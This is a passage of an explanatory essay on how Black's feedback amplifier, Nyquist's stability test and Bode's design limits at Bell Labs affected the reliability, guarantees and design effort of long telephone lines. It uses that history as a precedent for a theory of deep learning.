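# Whether feedback and communication theory made engineered systems more reliable or just easier to design, and what this suggests about a theory of deep learning

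## What problem did these theories solve, and what does "more reliable" mean?

Feedback theory and communication theory are branches of engineering mathematics developed between 1927 and 1948, largely at the American telephone company AT&T and its research arm, Bell Telephone Laboratories. Feedback theory covers devices that return part of their output to their input, including the conditions under which they settle down instead of oscillating. Communication theory covers how fast data can be sent over a noisy channel and how far errors can be reduced at the receiving end. Both grew out of the practical work of sending speech and telegraph signals over long distances.

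The episode is a natural precedent for a theory of deep learning, the training of the many-layered neural networks behind current AI systems. A mature theory might let developers prove that a system is safe, or it might mostly help them build more capable systems sooner. How encouraging the precedent is depends on whether the mathematics changed how often telephone equipment failed, what engineers could prove about it, or how easily they could design it.

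### Long-distance telephony in the 1920s

A telephone turns a voice into an electrical wave, and every mile of wire absorbs part of it. Thicker copper absorbs less, but its cost rose with the square of the distance, according to *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, Mindell's (1996) history of control engineering. Coils placed at regular intervals along the line reduced the loss, and by 1911 they had extended the network 2,100 miles from New York to Denver, where listeners could barely understand the speech. Longer lines needed repeaters, which are amplifiers placed along the line to add energy to the signal. AT&T opened its New York to San Francisco line in 1915 with eight vacuum-tube repeaters, and a three-minute call cost more than twenty dollars.

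Telegraph companies had solved their version of the problem decades earlier. A weak telegraph pulse only has to trip a relay, which then sends a clean new pulse from a local battery. Guarnieri (2017), in *Negative Feedback, Amplifiers, Governors, and More*, points out that this could not work for telephones, whose signals are analog, because the exact shape of the wave carries the speech. A telephone repeater has to copy that shape, along with any distortion already in it.

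The gain of an amplifier is the factor by which it multiplies a signal. Gains and losses along a line also multiply, so engineers work with their logarithms, which add. The unit is the decibel, which Martin (1929) defined in *Decibel* as ten times the common logarithm of the ratio between two powers. Ten decibels is a tenfold ratio, twenty is a hundredfold ratio, and three is very nearly a doubling. In the late 1920s, the magazine Radio Broadcast described a New York to Chicago circuit for music and speech. The power leaving at Chicago was four times the power entering at New York, an overall gain of six decibels, though the power fell and rose considerably at the stations in between.

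Earlier papers measure signal loss in "miles of standard cable", each a little under one decibel. *Telephone Transmission Over Long Cable Circuits* (Clark, 1923) gives figures in this unit for a 1,000-mile cable circuit. The line lost 500 miles' worth of signal and the repeaters restored 488, so the listener heard speech as faint as if it had crossed 12 miles of standard cable. Clark estimated that without the repeaters, the sender would have had to supply about 50 quadrillion times the power output of the sun.

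The net loss of twelve miles is a small difference between a large loss and a large gain, so if the total gain falls by one percent, the net loss grows by almost five miles and the received power drops to about a third. Kline's *Harold Black and the Negative-Feedback Amplifier* lists supply voltage, temperature and the aging of the tubes as sources of drift, the slow change of an amplifier's gain. Heat and cold also changed the wire, and Clark calculated that over a year this altered the power arriving over a 1,000-mile overhead cable by a factor of more than ten billion.

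To keep such circuits usable, Clark wrote, AT&T set tight inspection limits for new tubes, checked the gain of each repeater periodically, and installed automatic regulators at every third or fourth station to adjust the gain as the cable's resistance changed. Technicians kept one of the tube voltages within 5 volts of 130, which limited the resulting error in a single repeater to 0.2 mile. But one of Clark's test circuits had 23 repeaters in a row. If all 23 voltages were at the same end of the permitted range, the errors would add up to 4.6 miles.

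Distortion is a change in the shape of the wave. An ideal amplifier multiplies large and small signals by the same factor, but the curve relating a vacuum tube's output to its input is a shallow S. This bend adds frequencies that were absent from the input. The distortion hardly mattered for a single conversation. Clark reported a test in which listeners had difficulty telling speech that had passed through 32 tubes in series from the original.

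Distortion began to matter when AT&T adopted carrier telephony, which put several conversations on one pair of wires by shifting each to its own frequency band. Stray frequencies from one call then landed in another call's band. Harold Black, a young engineer who took up the problem in 1921, worked out that distortion grows roughly in proportion to the number of amplifiers in a chain. In a chain of 1,000, each amplifier could produce only a thousandth of the distortion acceptable in one working alone. Black's problem therefore came more from AT&T's attempt to carry more calls on the same wires than from a failing service.

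Noise is any power on the line that isn't part of the conversation, including interference from nearby telegraph and power circuits, leakage from other calls, and the random motion of electrons in the wire. An amplifier raises noise and signal together, so more gain can't recover a signal that has faded into the noise. This is why repeaters have to be placed along the route instead of all at the far end.

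The last basic term is phase, a wave's position in its cycle, which engineers measure in degrees, with 360 to a full cycle. Two equal waves reinforce each other when they are in phase and cancel when they are 180 degrees apart. Phase matters because a two-way repeater contains an amplifier for each direction, and a little of each one's output leaks into the other's input, forming a loop. If a wave travels round the loop and returns in phase and exactly as strong as it left, it sustains itself, and if it returns stronger, it usually grows. The circuit then oscillates without any input, which telephone engineers called singing.

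Mindell found that Black used "stability" to mean that an amplifier's gain stays constant as its batteries weaken and its tubes age. Harry Nyquist, the AT&T physicist who analysed Black's amplifier, used the word in what is now its usual sense, that disturbances die away instead of growing into oscillation. An amplifier can have either property without the other.

### Three things that "reliable" can mean

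Course notes from the University of Texas define reliability as the probability that a system performs its function satisfactorily for a given period, and add that success must first be clearly defined. Everyday use is looser, and an engineer who credits a theory with making equipment "reliable" could mean that it lowered the failure rate, provided a guarantee or reduced design effort. The failure rate is how often a part or system stops doing its job, per unit of time or per use. A guarantee is a proof that the system has some property, provided stated assumptions hold. Design effort is the time, money and number of trials it takes to reach a working design.

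One of these can improve without the others. If a carpenter switches to better screws, the shelves' failure rate drops, but nobody has proved anything about them, and each shelf takes as long to plan as before.

Now suppose an engineer calculates that the existing shelf will hold 40 kilograms if the brackets sit in sound brick. This guarantee is useful, but it doesn't change the shelf. The shelf will fall as often as it did last year, particularly if the owner loads it with 60 kilograms or the brick is crumbling.

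Finally, a printed table of board thicknesses and spans lets the carpenter pick a board in a minute instead of trying three. This greatly reduces design effort, but if trial and error already produced equally strong shelves, the failure rate stays the same. The carpenter can also use the table's figures without a proof of them.

Improving one outcome often improves another. For example, an owner who knows the 40-kilogram limit may stay under it, but we would need separate evidence that the owner does.

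The telephone literature mixes these meanings too. *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers* (Black, 1934) calls the performance of a correctly designed feedback amplifier "perfectly reliable". The phrase comes right after a warning about singing (unwanted oscillation) and the control of phase, and it refers to steady behaviour in a working amplifier rather than to how often tubes burned out.

### Why long chains are unforgiving

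For parts that simply stop working, the basic arithmetic is short. Let each part fail at a small constant rate r, so that its chance of failing in a brief interval is r times the length of the interval. Its chance of lasting a time t is then exp(−rt). If a system has N such parts, needs every one of them, and the parts fail independently, the individual chances multiply:

chance of no failure in time t = exp(−rt) × exp(−rt) × … (N times) = exp(−Nrt)

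The parts' failure rates add. According to lecture notes from Auburn University, a system of N parts, each with failure rate r, therefore has a mean time to failure of 1/(Nr), one Nth of the mean for a single part.

Mindell's repeater counts show what this does to a telephone line. The first transcontinental line needed fewer than ten repeaters. A carrier system over the same distance needed forty, and an equivalent cable would have taken two hundred. Take an invented but convenient failure rate of one per 10,000 hours for each repeater:

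| Repeaters in the chain | Mean time to first failure | Chance of a week with no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 hours (about 14 months) | 98% |
| 10 | 1,000 hours (about 6 weeks) | 85% |
| 40 | 250 hours (about 10 days) | 51% |
| 200 | 50 hours (about 2 days) | 3% |

The individual repeater is the same in every row. For the 200-repeater line to be as reliable as a single repeater, each of its repeaters would have to be 200 times less likely to fail. Black's calculation about distortion has the same form, except that imperfections add up instead of failure rates.

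NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page in the US standards agency's engineering handbook, treats the formula as the "series" model, in which the first component to fail brings down the system. Redundancy, meaning extra parts that let a system survive a fault, requires a different calculation and can give the system far better odds of working. The formula also assumes that components fail independently, but one ice storm can take out a dozen repeaters together. It doesn't cover drift either. The signal on a line can become too faint to use while every repeater is still working, and whether that counts as a failure depends on the definition of success.

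### Keeping a gain or spending it

In exp(−Nrt), the number of parts, N, matters as much as the failure rate of each part, r. Suppose better theory or manufacturing cuts r to a tenth. A telephone company can leave its line unchanged and keep the gain as extra margin, making failures ten times rarer. Or it can use the gain for scale by building a line with ten times as many repeaters, which returns Nr to its original value. Customers would then notice no fewer breakdowns, though they might get cheaper calls or reach more distant cities. Other companies might use the gain to improve performance or lower costs.

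Engineers were making this kind of choice before there was any theory of feedback amplifiers. In 1920 AT&T finished removing the loading coils from the transcontinental line, which raised the loss along the wire from the equivalent of 56 miles of standard cable to 120. Clark explained that this was worth doing because the signal now crossed the continent in 0.02 seconds instead of 0.07, which made echoes far less troublesome, and because improved repeaters more than made up for the extra loss, so that seven times as much power reached the listener. AT&T had used the improvement in repeaters to give callers a clearly better line, but that line depended much more heavily on its amplifiers, which now had to supply 108 miles' worth of gain instead of 35.

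In a smaller example from Black's paper, feedback reduces the noise that leaks into an amplifier from its power supply. A designer could use this reduction to make the amplifier quieter or, as Black noted, to put less expensive filters in the supply.

Engineers can reasonably use a gain in reliability to build a larger system. A transcontinental line that works with two hundred repeaters is a considerable achievement, and it is far more reliable per repeater or per mile than its predecessor. But the whole system may not fail less often, and neither figure is evidence that it does.

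The hypothesis to test against the history is therefore that theory makes improvements possible, and that people decide separately whether to use them for reliability or for something else. If engineers mostly chose reliability, failures per circuit should have fallen while the circuits stayed much the same. If they mostly chose longer, cheaper or more crowded circuits, failures per circuit should have held roughly level. With neural networks, the corresponding choice would be between training a similar model with more margin for error and training a more capable one.

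### Dates

Kline supplies the dates for Black, Nyquist and Bode, and Guarnieri the one for Shannon.

- 1927: Harold Black conceives the negative-feedback amplifier, which returns part of its output to its input so as to oppose errors, on a ferry to work on 2 August.
- 1932: Harry Nyquist publishes a test for whether a feedback amplifier will sing.
- 1940: Hendrik Bode publishes the relations between gain and phase that limit what a feedback designer can achieve.
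- 1945: Bode's book sets out the design method in full.
- 1948: Claude Shannon publishes the theory of channel capacity, the highest rate at which data can cross a noisy channel with as few errors as desired.

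## What did Black's feedback amplifier make steadier, and what could still fail?

Black's invention keeps an amplifier's gain nearly constant as its tubes age and its supply voltage varies, and it greatly reduces distortion. It does not prevent tubes from burning out. Both facts follow from a few lines of algebra that Black wrote on a blank page of the New York Times during a ferry ride in August 1927.

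By then Black had spent almost six years on more direct approaches. Mindell recounts that Black and Mervin Kelly, who ran tube research, tried and failed to make a vacuum tube whose output varied linearly with its input. Black then built an amplifier that isolated its distortion by subtracting the input from a scaled-down copy of the output, and used a second amplifier to cancel that distortion. This worked in the laboratory, but someone had to readjust it every hour.

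### Giving up gain

The designer of a feedback amplifier starts with far more gain than the line needs. Black suggested 40 decibels extra, which multiplies the power by 10,000. A network of simple parts such as resistors then returns a small fraction of the output to the input, where it opposes the incoming signal and lowers the gain to the level the line needs.

Call the amplifier's own gain A, measured as a ratio of voltages, and the returned fraction b. If the input is x and the output is y, the amplifier receives x − by and multiplies it by A:

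y = A(x − by)

Collecting the terms in y gives the gain with feedback:

y/x = A/(1 + Ab)

The product Ab is the loop gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a signal. Black wrote the same result as μ/(1 − μβ), using a different sign convention. His μβ includes the reversal that makes the feedback oppose the input, so it equals −Ab.

When Ab is much larger than 1, the overall gain is close to 1/b, so it depends on the feedback network and barely on the tubes. A small percentage change in A changes the overall gain by only 1/(1 + Ab) of that percentage.

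Suppose A is 10,000 and b is 0.01. The loop gain is 100, and the overall gain is 10,000/101, or 99.0. If aging tubes reduce A by 20%, the overall gain becomes 8,000/81, or 98.8, a drop of only 0.25%. The table shows the same amplifier as its tubes get worse.

| Gain of the tubes alone (A) | Gain with feedback | Loss of overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.0 | none |
| 8,000 | 98.8 | 0.25% |
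| 1,000 | 90.9 | 8% |
| 100 | 50.0 | 49% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

Feedback works by giving up excess gain, so the tubes can lose nine-tenths of their gain before the overall gain falls by a tenth. Further losses lower the overall gain much more sharply, and if A falls to zero there is no output, whatever the value of b.

Feedback also reduces distortion. If the tubes add an unwanted voltage d to the output, the output with feedback is Ax/(1 + Ab) + d/(1 + Ab). Feedback divides both the signal and the distortion by 1 + Ab, but a larger input restores the signal and leaves the distortion at about a hundredth of its old level in this example. Black noted that this is an approximation, because the returned wave contains some distortion.

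Feedback can't remove noise that arrives with the signal. It also can't correct an error in the feedback network. If b is 1% too high, the gain is about 1% too low. Designers could accept the second limit because, as Mindell points out, resistors, capacitors and coils hold their values much better than tubes do.

### Black's measurements and the Morristown trial

Black's 1934 paper reports that the gain of a real feedback amplifier changed by less than 0.01 decibels when the plate voltage, the tubes' main supply voltage, rose from 240 to 260 volts. Black put the change in a conventional amplifier of similar size at about 0.7 decibels, or 17% in power. At full load, the feedback amplifier's distortion products were 75 decibels below the signal, compared with 35 decibels for the conventional amplifier. Relative to the signal, they had one ten-thousandth of the power of the conventional amplifier's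 distortion products.

These figures come from the amplifier's inventor, who had reason to favour it, but the paper also includes a more demanding test of the theory. On another amplifier, Black increased the feedback in steps and measured the harmonics, which are distortion at multiples of the signal's frequency. For each decibel that the gain fell, the harmonics also fell by one decibel, over a range of 65 decibels, as the formula predicts.

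AT&T tested the amplifiers in a long chain at Morristown, New Jersey, in 1930 and 1931. Clark and Kendall's *Communication by carrier in cable* (1933) describes a 25-mile loop of underground cable with enough wire pairs for nine circuits, each 850 miles long. Engineers joined the pairs at their ends so that a signal went round the loop 34 times, and they put all the repeaters in one laboratory. Black reports that 70 of the repeaters operated one after another.

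If a 20-volt rise reached 70 conventional amplifiers at once, their drifts would add up to 49 decibels, an 80,000-fold change in power. Seventy feedback amplifiers would together drift by at most 0.7 decibels, about as much as one conventional amplifier.

The 49 decibels is a worst case. The supply at Morristown normally stayed within 2 volts of 250. If drift is proportional to the change in voltage, that 4-volt range would move the conventional chain by about 10 decibels and the feedback chain by 0.14. On a real route, the voltages at different stations would vary separately, so some of the drifts would cancel. But 10 decibels is a tenfold change in power, and voltage was only one source of drift.

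The engineers also simulated a connection 12,000 kilometres long, about the length of the nine circuits joined end to end. According to Guarnieri, the repeaters made up for a loss of about 12,000 decibels and the speech quality was excellent. If the repeaters' total gain in decibels had been off by a thousandth, the volume would have been wrong by about 12 decibels.

The Morristown test gave convincing evidence about transmission quality but much weaker evidence about breakdowns. Black's paper doesn't report how many amplifiers failed, and repeaters in a single laboratory are easier to maintain than repeaters spread across a continent.

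### What feedback left alone, and what it made worse

Feedback prevented many failures if a circuit counts as failed whenever its volume drifts out of limits. Maintenance staff also no longer had to keep adjusting the amplifiers to hold them steady. But feedback by itself did not keep any repeater from going dead.

The cable was outside the feedback loop, so feedback could not correct for changes in the cable's loss as the temperature varied. The Morristown engineers needed a separate motor-driven regulator for that. It adjusted the frequency response as well as the gain, because the loss changed by different amounts at different frequencies. Overhead cable was even harder to regulate. Green and Green (1938), in *A Carrier Telephone System for Toll Cables*, reported that overhead cable's loss varied about three times as much as underground cable's over the full range of temperature, and often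 changed several hundred times as fast.

Feedback also made amplifiers more likely to sing, or oscillate on their own. A signal takes time to go round the loop, and at some frequency this delay amounts to half a cycle. The returned wave then reinforces the input instead of opposing it, and if it is strong enough, the amplifier can sing. Raising the loop gain to make the amplifier steadier therefore also raises the risk of singing. Black warned that designers had to control phase far above and below the frequencies in use, because singing usually started outside that range.

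Accounts differ on how well Black understood this in 1927. Half a century later, he recalled realising on the ferry that the scheme would work if he could keep the amplifier from oscillating. Mindell checked this story against the patent file and found that the original application of August 1928 doesn't mention singing (oscillation). A revised application of 1932 does, but only to say that the invention is not concerned with it "except in a very secondary way". Alton Dickieson, Black's laboratory assistant, recalled that Black "simply assumed that it did not sing" and lacked the mathematics to analyse the problem.

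There is some evidence on Black's side. Kline reports that Black had difficulty with singing during development and devised a design rule to prevent it, which Nyquist considered too strict. In a 1977 interview, which ETHW's *Oral-History:Harold S. Black* reproduces, Black said that "singing margin" was a familiar term from work on carrier systems in the early 1920s. (ETHW is an online archive of engineering history.)

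The accounts are compatible if Black knew singing as a practical problem but had no general theory of when it would occur. The 1934 paper supports this reading. In it, Black wrote that he had at first expected an amplifier to sing whenever the wave came back in phase and at least as strong as it left. Experiments suggested that the condition was more complicated, so he took the results to Nyquist, who worked out a general test for stability.

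In Mindell's account, unlike the usual story, engineers built and tested feedback amplifiers before they had a published theory of when one would be stable. Simple algebra showed Black what feedback could achieve and ended years of fruitless attempts. He had a working amplifier on 29 December 1927, less than five months after the ferry ride, and it reduced distortion by a factor of 100,000. Nyquist published the stability test in 1932, after the Morristown trial.

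### A slow patent

Black applied for a patent in 1928 and received it in December 1937. According to Kline, the application had 52 pages and 126 claims, and the examiners objected to many of the claims, apparently because the idea contradicted accepted theory. The British Patent Office treated the application like one for a perpetual-motion machine and refused to approve it without a working model. Black, however, attributed the American delay to his own refusal to give up a single claim.

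Black's colleagues were sceptical too. Harold Arnold, the director of research at Bell Laboratories, told him to design conventional amplifiers instead. Engineers who had struggled for years to get gain out of vacuum tubes thought it absurd to give most of it up. They also expected any amplifier that fed its output back to its input to oscillate.

Nyquist's analysis helped to answer the second objection, but tests of the hardware also did much to persuade engineers. *Harold S. Black and the Negative Feedback Amplifier* (Brittain, 1997) reports that the Morristown tests convinced even the more sceptical ones. By the time the US patent was granted, AT&T had both a practical amplifier and a theory of it.

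### More calls on each wire

The Bell System, AT&T's group of telephone companies, used the new amplifiers mainly to add capacity, which had been Black's aim from the beginning. In the 1977 interview, Black described spending Thanksgiving Day of 1921 at home, calculating how good an amplifier would have to be to carry more channels. The chart of these calculations eventually ran from one channel to 3,000. Black's colleagues were struggling with three and couldn't see the point, but a supervisor let Black continue as long as it didn't interfere with other work.

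More channels also made distortion a matter of privacy, because some of it reached the neighbouring channel as intelligible speech.

The Morristown system never went into commercial use. Green and Green explain that during the Depression the Bell System expected to need few new long-distance circuits for several years. Engineers used the time to adapt the method to cable already in place, which totaled more than 15,000 miles. The result was the type K system of 1938, which carried twelve conversations on two pairs of wires, one pair for each direction.

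Adoption was gradual. *An Improved Three-Channel Carrier Telephone System* (1939) counted about 750,000 miles of carrier circuit in the Bell System, almost 90% of it from type C, a three-channel system that had entered service before Black's ferry ride. The larger effect came in the 1940s. Mindell reports that the country's capacity doubled between 1940 and 1947, and that type K, which could work over distances of up to 4,000 miles, supplied 70% of the increase. By 1934 engineers were planning a coaxial cable system that would put several hundred conversations through each amplifier and might need several hundred amplifiers in a row.

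This expansion made each breakdown more serious. A dead amplifier in a type K line interrupted twelve conversations instead of one. At the terminals, many systems shared the equipment that generated the carrier frequencies, the steady tones used to shift each call to its own band. Chesnut, Ilgenfritz and Kenner (1938), in *Cable Carrier Telephone Terminals*, state that one set of this equipment could serve 120 two-way channels and that its failure would silence them all.

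To deal with this, the designers gave the carrier supply a complete duplicate, which switched on automatically if the regular one failed. The duplicate's oscillator ran all the time to avoid a startup delay. Protective resistors kept a short circuit in one terminal from cutting off the others.

Each repeater station had a spare amplifier that technicians could substitute for one in use without interrupting service. They still had to test the tubes routinely. Feedback made the output a poor guide to a tube's condition, since a badly worn tube might lower the overall gain by only a few percent. Type K amplifiers had test sockets that let technicians measure the current through each tube while calls continued.

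The Bell System also planned to keep a complete spare circuit for each direction of transmission. A technician could connect the spare alongside a faulty circuit and switch over with a key, which disturbed the calls for one or two milliseconds.

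## What do Nyquist's and Bode's results guarantee?

Nyquist's test lets an engineer predict whether a feedback amplifier will oscillate before closing the loop. Bode's results limit how much feedback an amplifier can have without oscillating. Both men proved their results, so these are guarantees in the strict sense, but they hold only under certain assumptions. They concern stability and don't predict how long an amplifier's tubes will last.

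### The puzzle Black took to Nyquist

Experiments had suggested to Black that an amplifier might not sing even when a wave returned in phase and at least as strong as it left, which was his original condition for singing.

Black's formula for the gain with feedback, A/(1 + Ab), doesn't show whether an amplifier will sing. If the wave returns in phase and twice as strong, Ab is −2 and the formula gives a finite gain of −A, even though such an amplifier usually sings.

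Nyquist's *Regeneration Theory* (1932) pointed out that the formula assumes the amplifier settles into a steady state. The formula gives the right output if it does, but engineers can't use it to tell whether it will. Adding up successive trips round the loop doesn't work either, because the sum leaves out how a wave builds up after it starts. If each trip multiplies the wave by r, the total is 1 + r + r² + r³ and so on, which grows without limit whenever r is larger than 1 in size. That would make every amplifier with a large loop gain unstable, but Nyquist knew of stable ones with a loop gain of about 100, in which the returning wave opposed the input.

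Nyquist instead considered a brief disturbance, such as a click, and asked whether its effects die away or keep growing. He proved that the answer depends only on how a certain curve winds around a certain point.

### How the test works

In the modern sign convention, the procedure is:

1. Break the loop, so that the amplifier no longer feeds itself.
2. Send a steady tone round the open loop and wait for the output to settle. Record how strong the returning wave is compared with the tone, and how far its phase has shifted. Repeat this at frequencies from far below the useful band to far above it.
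3. Plot each result as a point whose distance from the centre is the strength ratio and whose angle is the phase shift. Join the points into a curve and add its mirror image in the horizontal axis.
4. Mark the critical point, −1. Here Ab = −1, so the wave comes back exactly as strong as it left and reinforces the input. (Nyquist and Black used the opposite sign, which puts this point at +1.)
5. Imagine a pointer with one end fixed at the critical point and the other following the whole curve. If the pointer makes no net turns, the amplifier will be stable once the loop is closed. Otherwise it will sing.

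This version applies to loops that are stable when open. If a system is unstable on its own, as some aircraft are, the pointer must make a particular number of turns instead.

The test explains how an amplifier can meet Black's condition without singing. Suppose the curve crosses the horizontal axis at −6, back at −3, and again at −0.5 on its way to the centre. At the first two crossings the wave returns in phase and stronger than it left. But those two crossings are in opposite directions, so the pointer's swings cancel and the amplifier is stable.

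If the gain is reduced to a quarter of its value, the crossings move to −1.5, −0.75 and −0.125. Only one of them now lies beyond −1, and the amplifier oscillates. Nyquist described amplifiers like this one, which are stable at low gain, become unstable as the gain rises, then become stable again, and may become unstable once more at a still higher gain.

Engineers call an amplifier of this kind conditionally stable. In *Relations Between Attenuation and Phase in Feedback Amplifier Design*, Bode gave two reasons to avoid it. The amplifier may start to oscillate when its tubes lose gain with age, and it may oscillate when someone switches it on, because the gain then has to climb from zero through the unstable range.

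### Measurements instead of equations

Tests for stability already existed. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois trace them to James Clerk Maxwell, who showed in 1868 that the stability of a steam-engine governor depends on the roots of an equation. Maxwell couldn't find the general condition for equations above the third degree. Edward Routh found it in 1876, and Adolf Hurwitz found an equivalent one in 1895.

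These methods start from the system's equation, so the engineer has to know how every component behaves. Nyquist's test needs only the loop's response to steady tones, which a technician can measure without a full model of the tubes. Nyquist also proved that this measured response is the quantity that appears in the theorem.

Peterson, Kreer and Ware emphasised in *Regeneration Theory and Experiment* (1934) that Nyquist's test isn't tied to any particular circuit. According to Mindell, they also compared it with Routh's test and found the two compatible. Black published measured curves for a stable amplifier and an unstable one. Nyquist had already proved the test, so it didn't depend on evidence from two amplifiers. The curves were useful mainly because they showed that engineers could measure a real loop well enough to apply the test.

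### A worked example

Consider a loop with three identical stages, which engineers write as

L(s) = K/(s + 1)³

K is the loop gain at very low frequencies. For a steady tone, s = jω, where j is the square root of −1 and ω is the frequency in suitable units. Each stage multiplies the wave's amplitude by 1/√(1 + ω²) and delays its phase by an angle whose tangent is ω. Three stages together multiply the amplitude by the cube of that factor and delay the phase by three times that angle.

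| Frequency (ω) | Phase lag round the loop | Loop gain if K = 4 | Loop gain if K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 80° | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 135° | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 1.23 | 153° | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 1.73 | 180° | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 215° | 0.13 | 0.32 |

The lag reaches 180 degrees at ω = 1.73, where the three stages together cut the gain to K/8. The amplifier is stable if K is below 8, because the curve then crosses the axis to the right of −1 and doesn't enclose that point. The crossing is at −0.5 when K is 4, and at −1.25 when K is 10, which makes the amplifier oscillate.

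This loop is simple enough to check by solving its equation. Each swing of a disturbance is about 61% smaller than the one before when K = 4, and about 30% larger when K = 10.

The example also shows why stability limits accuracy. Feedback divides slow errors by 1 + K, so this design cannot reduce them below a ninth of their original size. A loop gain of 100 would need stages whose gains fall off at different frequencies.

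### Margins

An amplifier with K = 7.9 passes Nyquist's test, but a tube with slightly more gain would make it oscillate. Bode therefore specified how far a design should stay from instability. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain could rise before the amplifier became unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the amplifier could tolerate at the frequency where the loop gain is 1. With K = 4, the gain margin is 2, or 6 decibels. The lag at that frequency is about 153 degrees, which is 27 short of 180, so the phase margin is about 27 degrees.

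Each margin measures tolerance to one kind of error when the other is absent. The amplifier in the example can withstand a 50% rise in gain or an extra 15 degrees of lag, but it oscillates if both occur together. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, calls this a major shortcoming of the two margins and also uses the shortest distance between the curve and the critical point. That distance is one third in the example, while aerospace recommendations typically range from one half to three quarters.

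Larger margins let the factory work to looser tolerances, but they leave less feedback for reducing errors. Bode advised designers to choose "as small margins as is safe". The mathematics describes this tradeoff, but the designer still has to decide what counts as safe. The engineers of the transatlantic telephone cable later had to make this decision for amplifiers on the sea floor. For military aircraft, official specifications eventually set fixed minimum margins.

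### Gain and phase are not independent

Bode proved that the more steeply the loop gain falls with frequency, the greater the lag. If the gain falls steadily by 6 decibels per octave (each doubling of frequency), the lag is 90 degrees. At 12 decibels per octave it is 180 degrees, which leaves no phase margin. Designers would like to keep the gain large throughout the useful band and then drop it suddenly just outside, so that it is below 1 before the lag reaches 180 degrees, but Bode's result makes this impossible.

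The general relation is

lag at frequency f₀ = (1/π) ∫ (dA/du) ln coth(|u|/2) du

The integral covers all frequencies. A is the loss around the loop in nepers (one neper is about 8.7 decibels), u is the natural logarithm of f/f₀, and the lag is in radians. The weight ln coth(|u|/2) is large near f₀ and small far from it, so the lag depends mostly on how steeply the gain falls near f₀.

The formula gives the smallest lag that a circuit with a given gain curve can have. A length of cable in the loop adds delay without changing the gain, and no component can remove that delay.

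The designer has to control the loop far above the highest useful frequency, a consequence Bode called "the price of the ticket". A fall of 10 decibels per octave leaves a phase margin of 30 degrees. At that rate, 30 decibels of feedback takes about three octaves to die away, and Bode added an octave or so to make sure that the gain stayed down. The designer therefore has to control the loop up to 16 times the highest useful frequency. For 60 decibels of feedback, the factor is more than 100. If the useful band goes up to 4 megahertz (million cycles per second), the designer has to control the loop up to 60 megahertz for 30 decibels of feedback and more than 400 megahertz for 60 decibels.

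### Reducing one error increases another

The sensitivity is S = 1/(1 + L), where L is the loop gain, including its phase. S is the factor by which feedback multiplies the amplifier's own errors, so feedback reduces errors at frequencies where the magnitude of S is below 1 and increases them where it is above 1.

Bode's sensitivity integral shows that an ordinary amplifier can't have the first without the second:

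∫ ln|S| dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero upward

On a graph of ln|S| against frequency, the area below zero must equal the area above it. Control engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place raises it elsewhere. In the example with K = 4, feedback reduces slow errors to a fifth of their size but triples those near ω = 1.4.

According to *Lecture 16* (Frazzoli, 2011), the conditions are that the closed loop is stable and that the loop gain falls faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. If the gain falls only as fast as 1/ω, as in a single-stage model, the integral is negative and feedback can reduce errors without a matching increase at other frequencies. Stray capacitance and delay generally rule this out in practice.

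If the system is unstable without feedback, the right-hand side is positive, because each disturbance that would grow as exp(pt) adds πp. Feedback must then increase errors at some frequencies more than it reduces them at others, as *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) explains.

By itself the integral would allow a designer to spread the increase so thinly over a huge range of frequencies that it hardly mattered. Real hardware responds predictably only up to some limit. Grauer uses a simplified sensitivity curve, proposed by the control engineer Gunter Stein, that rises to a peak at frequency Ω₁ and stays there until the hardware's limit, Ω₂. The peak is then

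exp[(πp + Ω₁)/Ω₂]

With Ω₁ = 1 and Ω₂ = 10, a system that is stable on its own has a peak of 1.1, so feedback increases errors by only about 11% at worst. The peak rises to 1.5 if p is 1 and to 2.8 if p is 3. An unstable system therefore needs fast hardware to keep the increase small.

### Ending hopeless searches

Bode began his 1940 paper by describing the frustration of engineers who design feedback loops. He wrote that the loop is always satisfactory "except for one little point", and that correcting that point causes trouble somewhere else. He compared this to trying to invent a perpetual-motion machine.

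Mindell recounts that in 1934 Bode had to design a network for the feedback path of an amplifier that others had already designed. Every version of the network made the amplifier unstable, and after a long struggle he redesigned the whole amplifier "in desperation".

The gain-phase relation lets an engineer see at the outset that such a task is impossible. The engineer can then look for better tubes, accept less feedback or settle for a narrower band. This saves design effort, though it doesn't improve any existing amplifier.

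A limit saves effort only if people use it, and according to the abstract of Stein's *Respect the Unstable* (1989), control engineers long paid less attention to Bode's results than signal processing engineers paid to Shannon's channel capacity. Grauer quotes Stein's recollection that teams working on an unstable aircraft "argued for years" over who was doing something wrong, when a short calculation would have shown that the specification was barely attainable. Grauer also found Stein's quick estimate too imprecise to set the limits for an actual design, so it is mainly useful as an early warning.

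### From cut-and-try to a drawn procedure

Bode's method begins with a skeleton of the circuit that contains little more than the tubes and their unavoidable stray capacitances. From this the designer calculates two numbers. One is fₐ, the frequency at which these parts alone would bring the loop gain down to 1. The other is n, the steepness of the fall there in units of 6 decibels per octave. If the useful band ends at f₁, the most feedback that the amplifier can have is

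40 log₁₀(4fₐ/(n f₁)) decibels

The designer then chooses the margins, subtracts the feedback lost to them, and draws the gain and phase curves that the loop should follow. Finally, the designer must find components that reproduce those curves, which Bode described as essentially routine for designers of equalizers, the networks that correct a line's frequency response.

Bode illustrated this with a three-stage repeater for coaxial cable, with a useful band up to 2 megahertz. In the skeleton, fₐ was just under 25 megahertz and n was 3, so the maximum feedback was 48 decibels. Bode chose margins of 15 decibels and 36 degrees, which lowered the available feedback by 20 decibels to 28. That reduces errors about 25-fold instead of 250-fold. He chose such wide margins partly because the feedback network also had to compensate for changes in the cable's temperature, and the amplifier had to stay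 stable at every setting. Engineers could raise the feedback on the finished amplifier to about 40 decibels before the amplifier oscillated.

The method also leads to designs that trial and error would be slow to find. In one example, a radio transmitter could have at most 17 decibels of feedback. Adding four low-power tubes to the loop raised that limit to 46 decibels, and adding ten raised it to 60, even though each tube adds some lag. Most of the extra gain served to offset the lag in the rest of the circuit.

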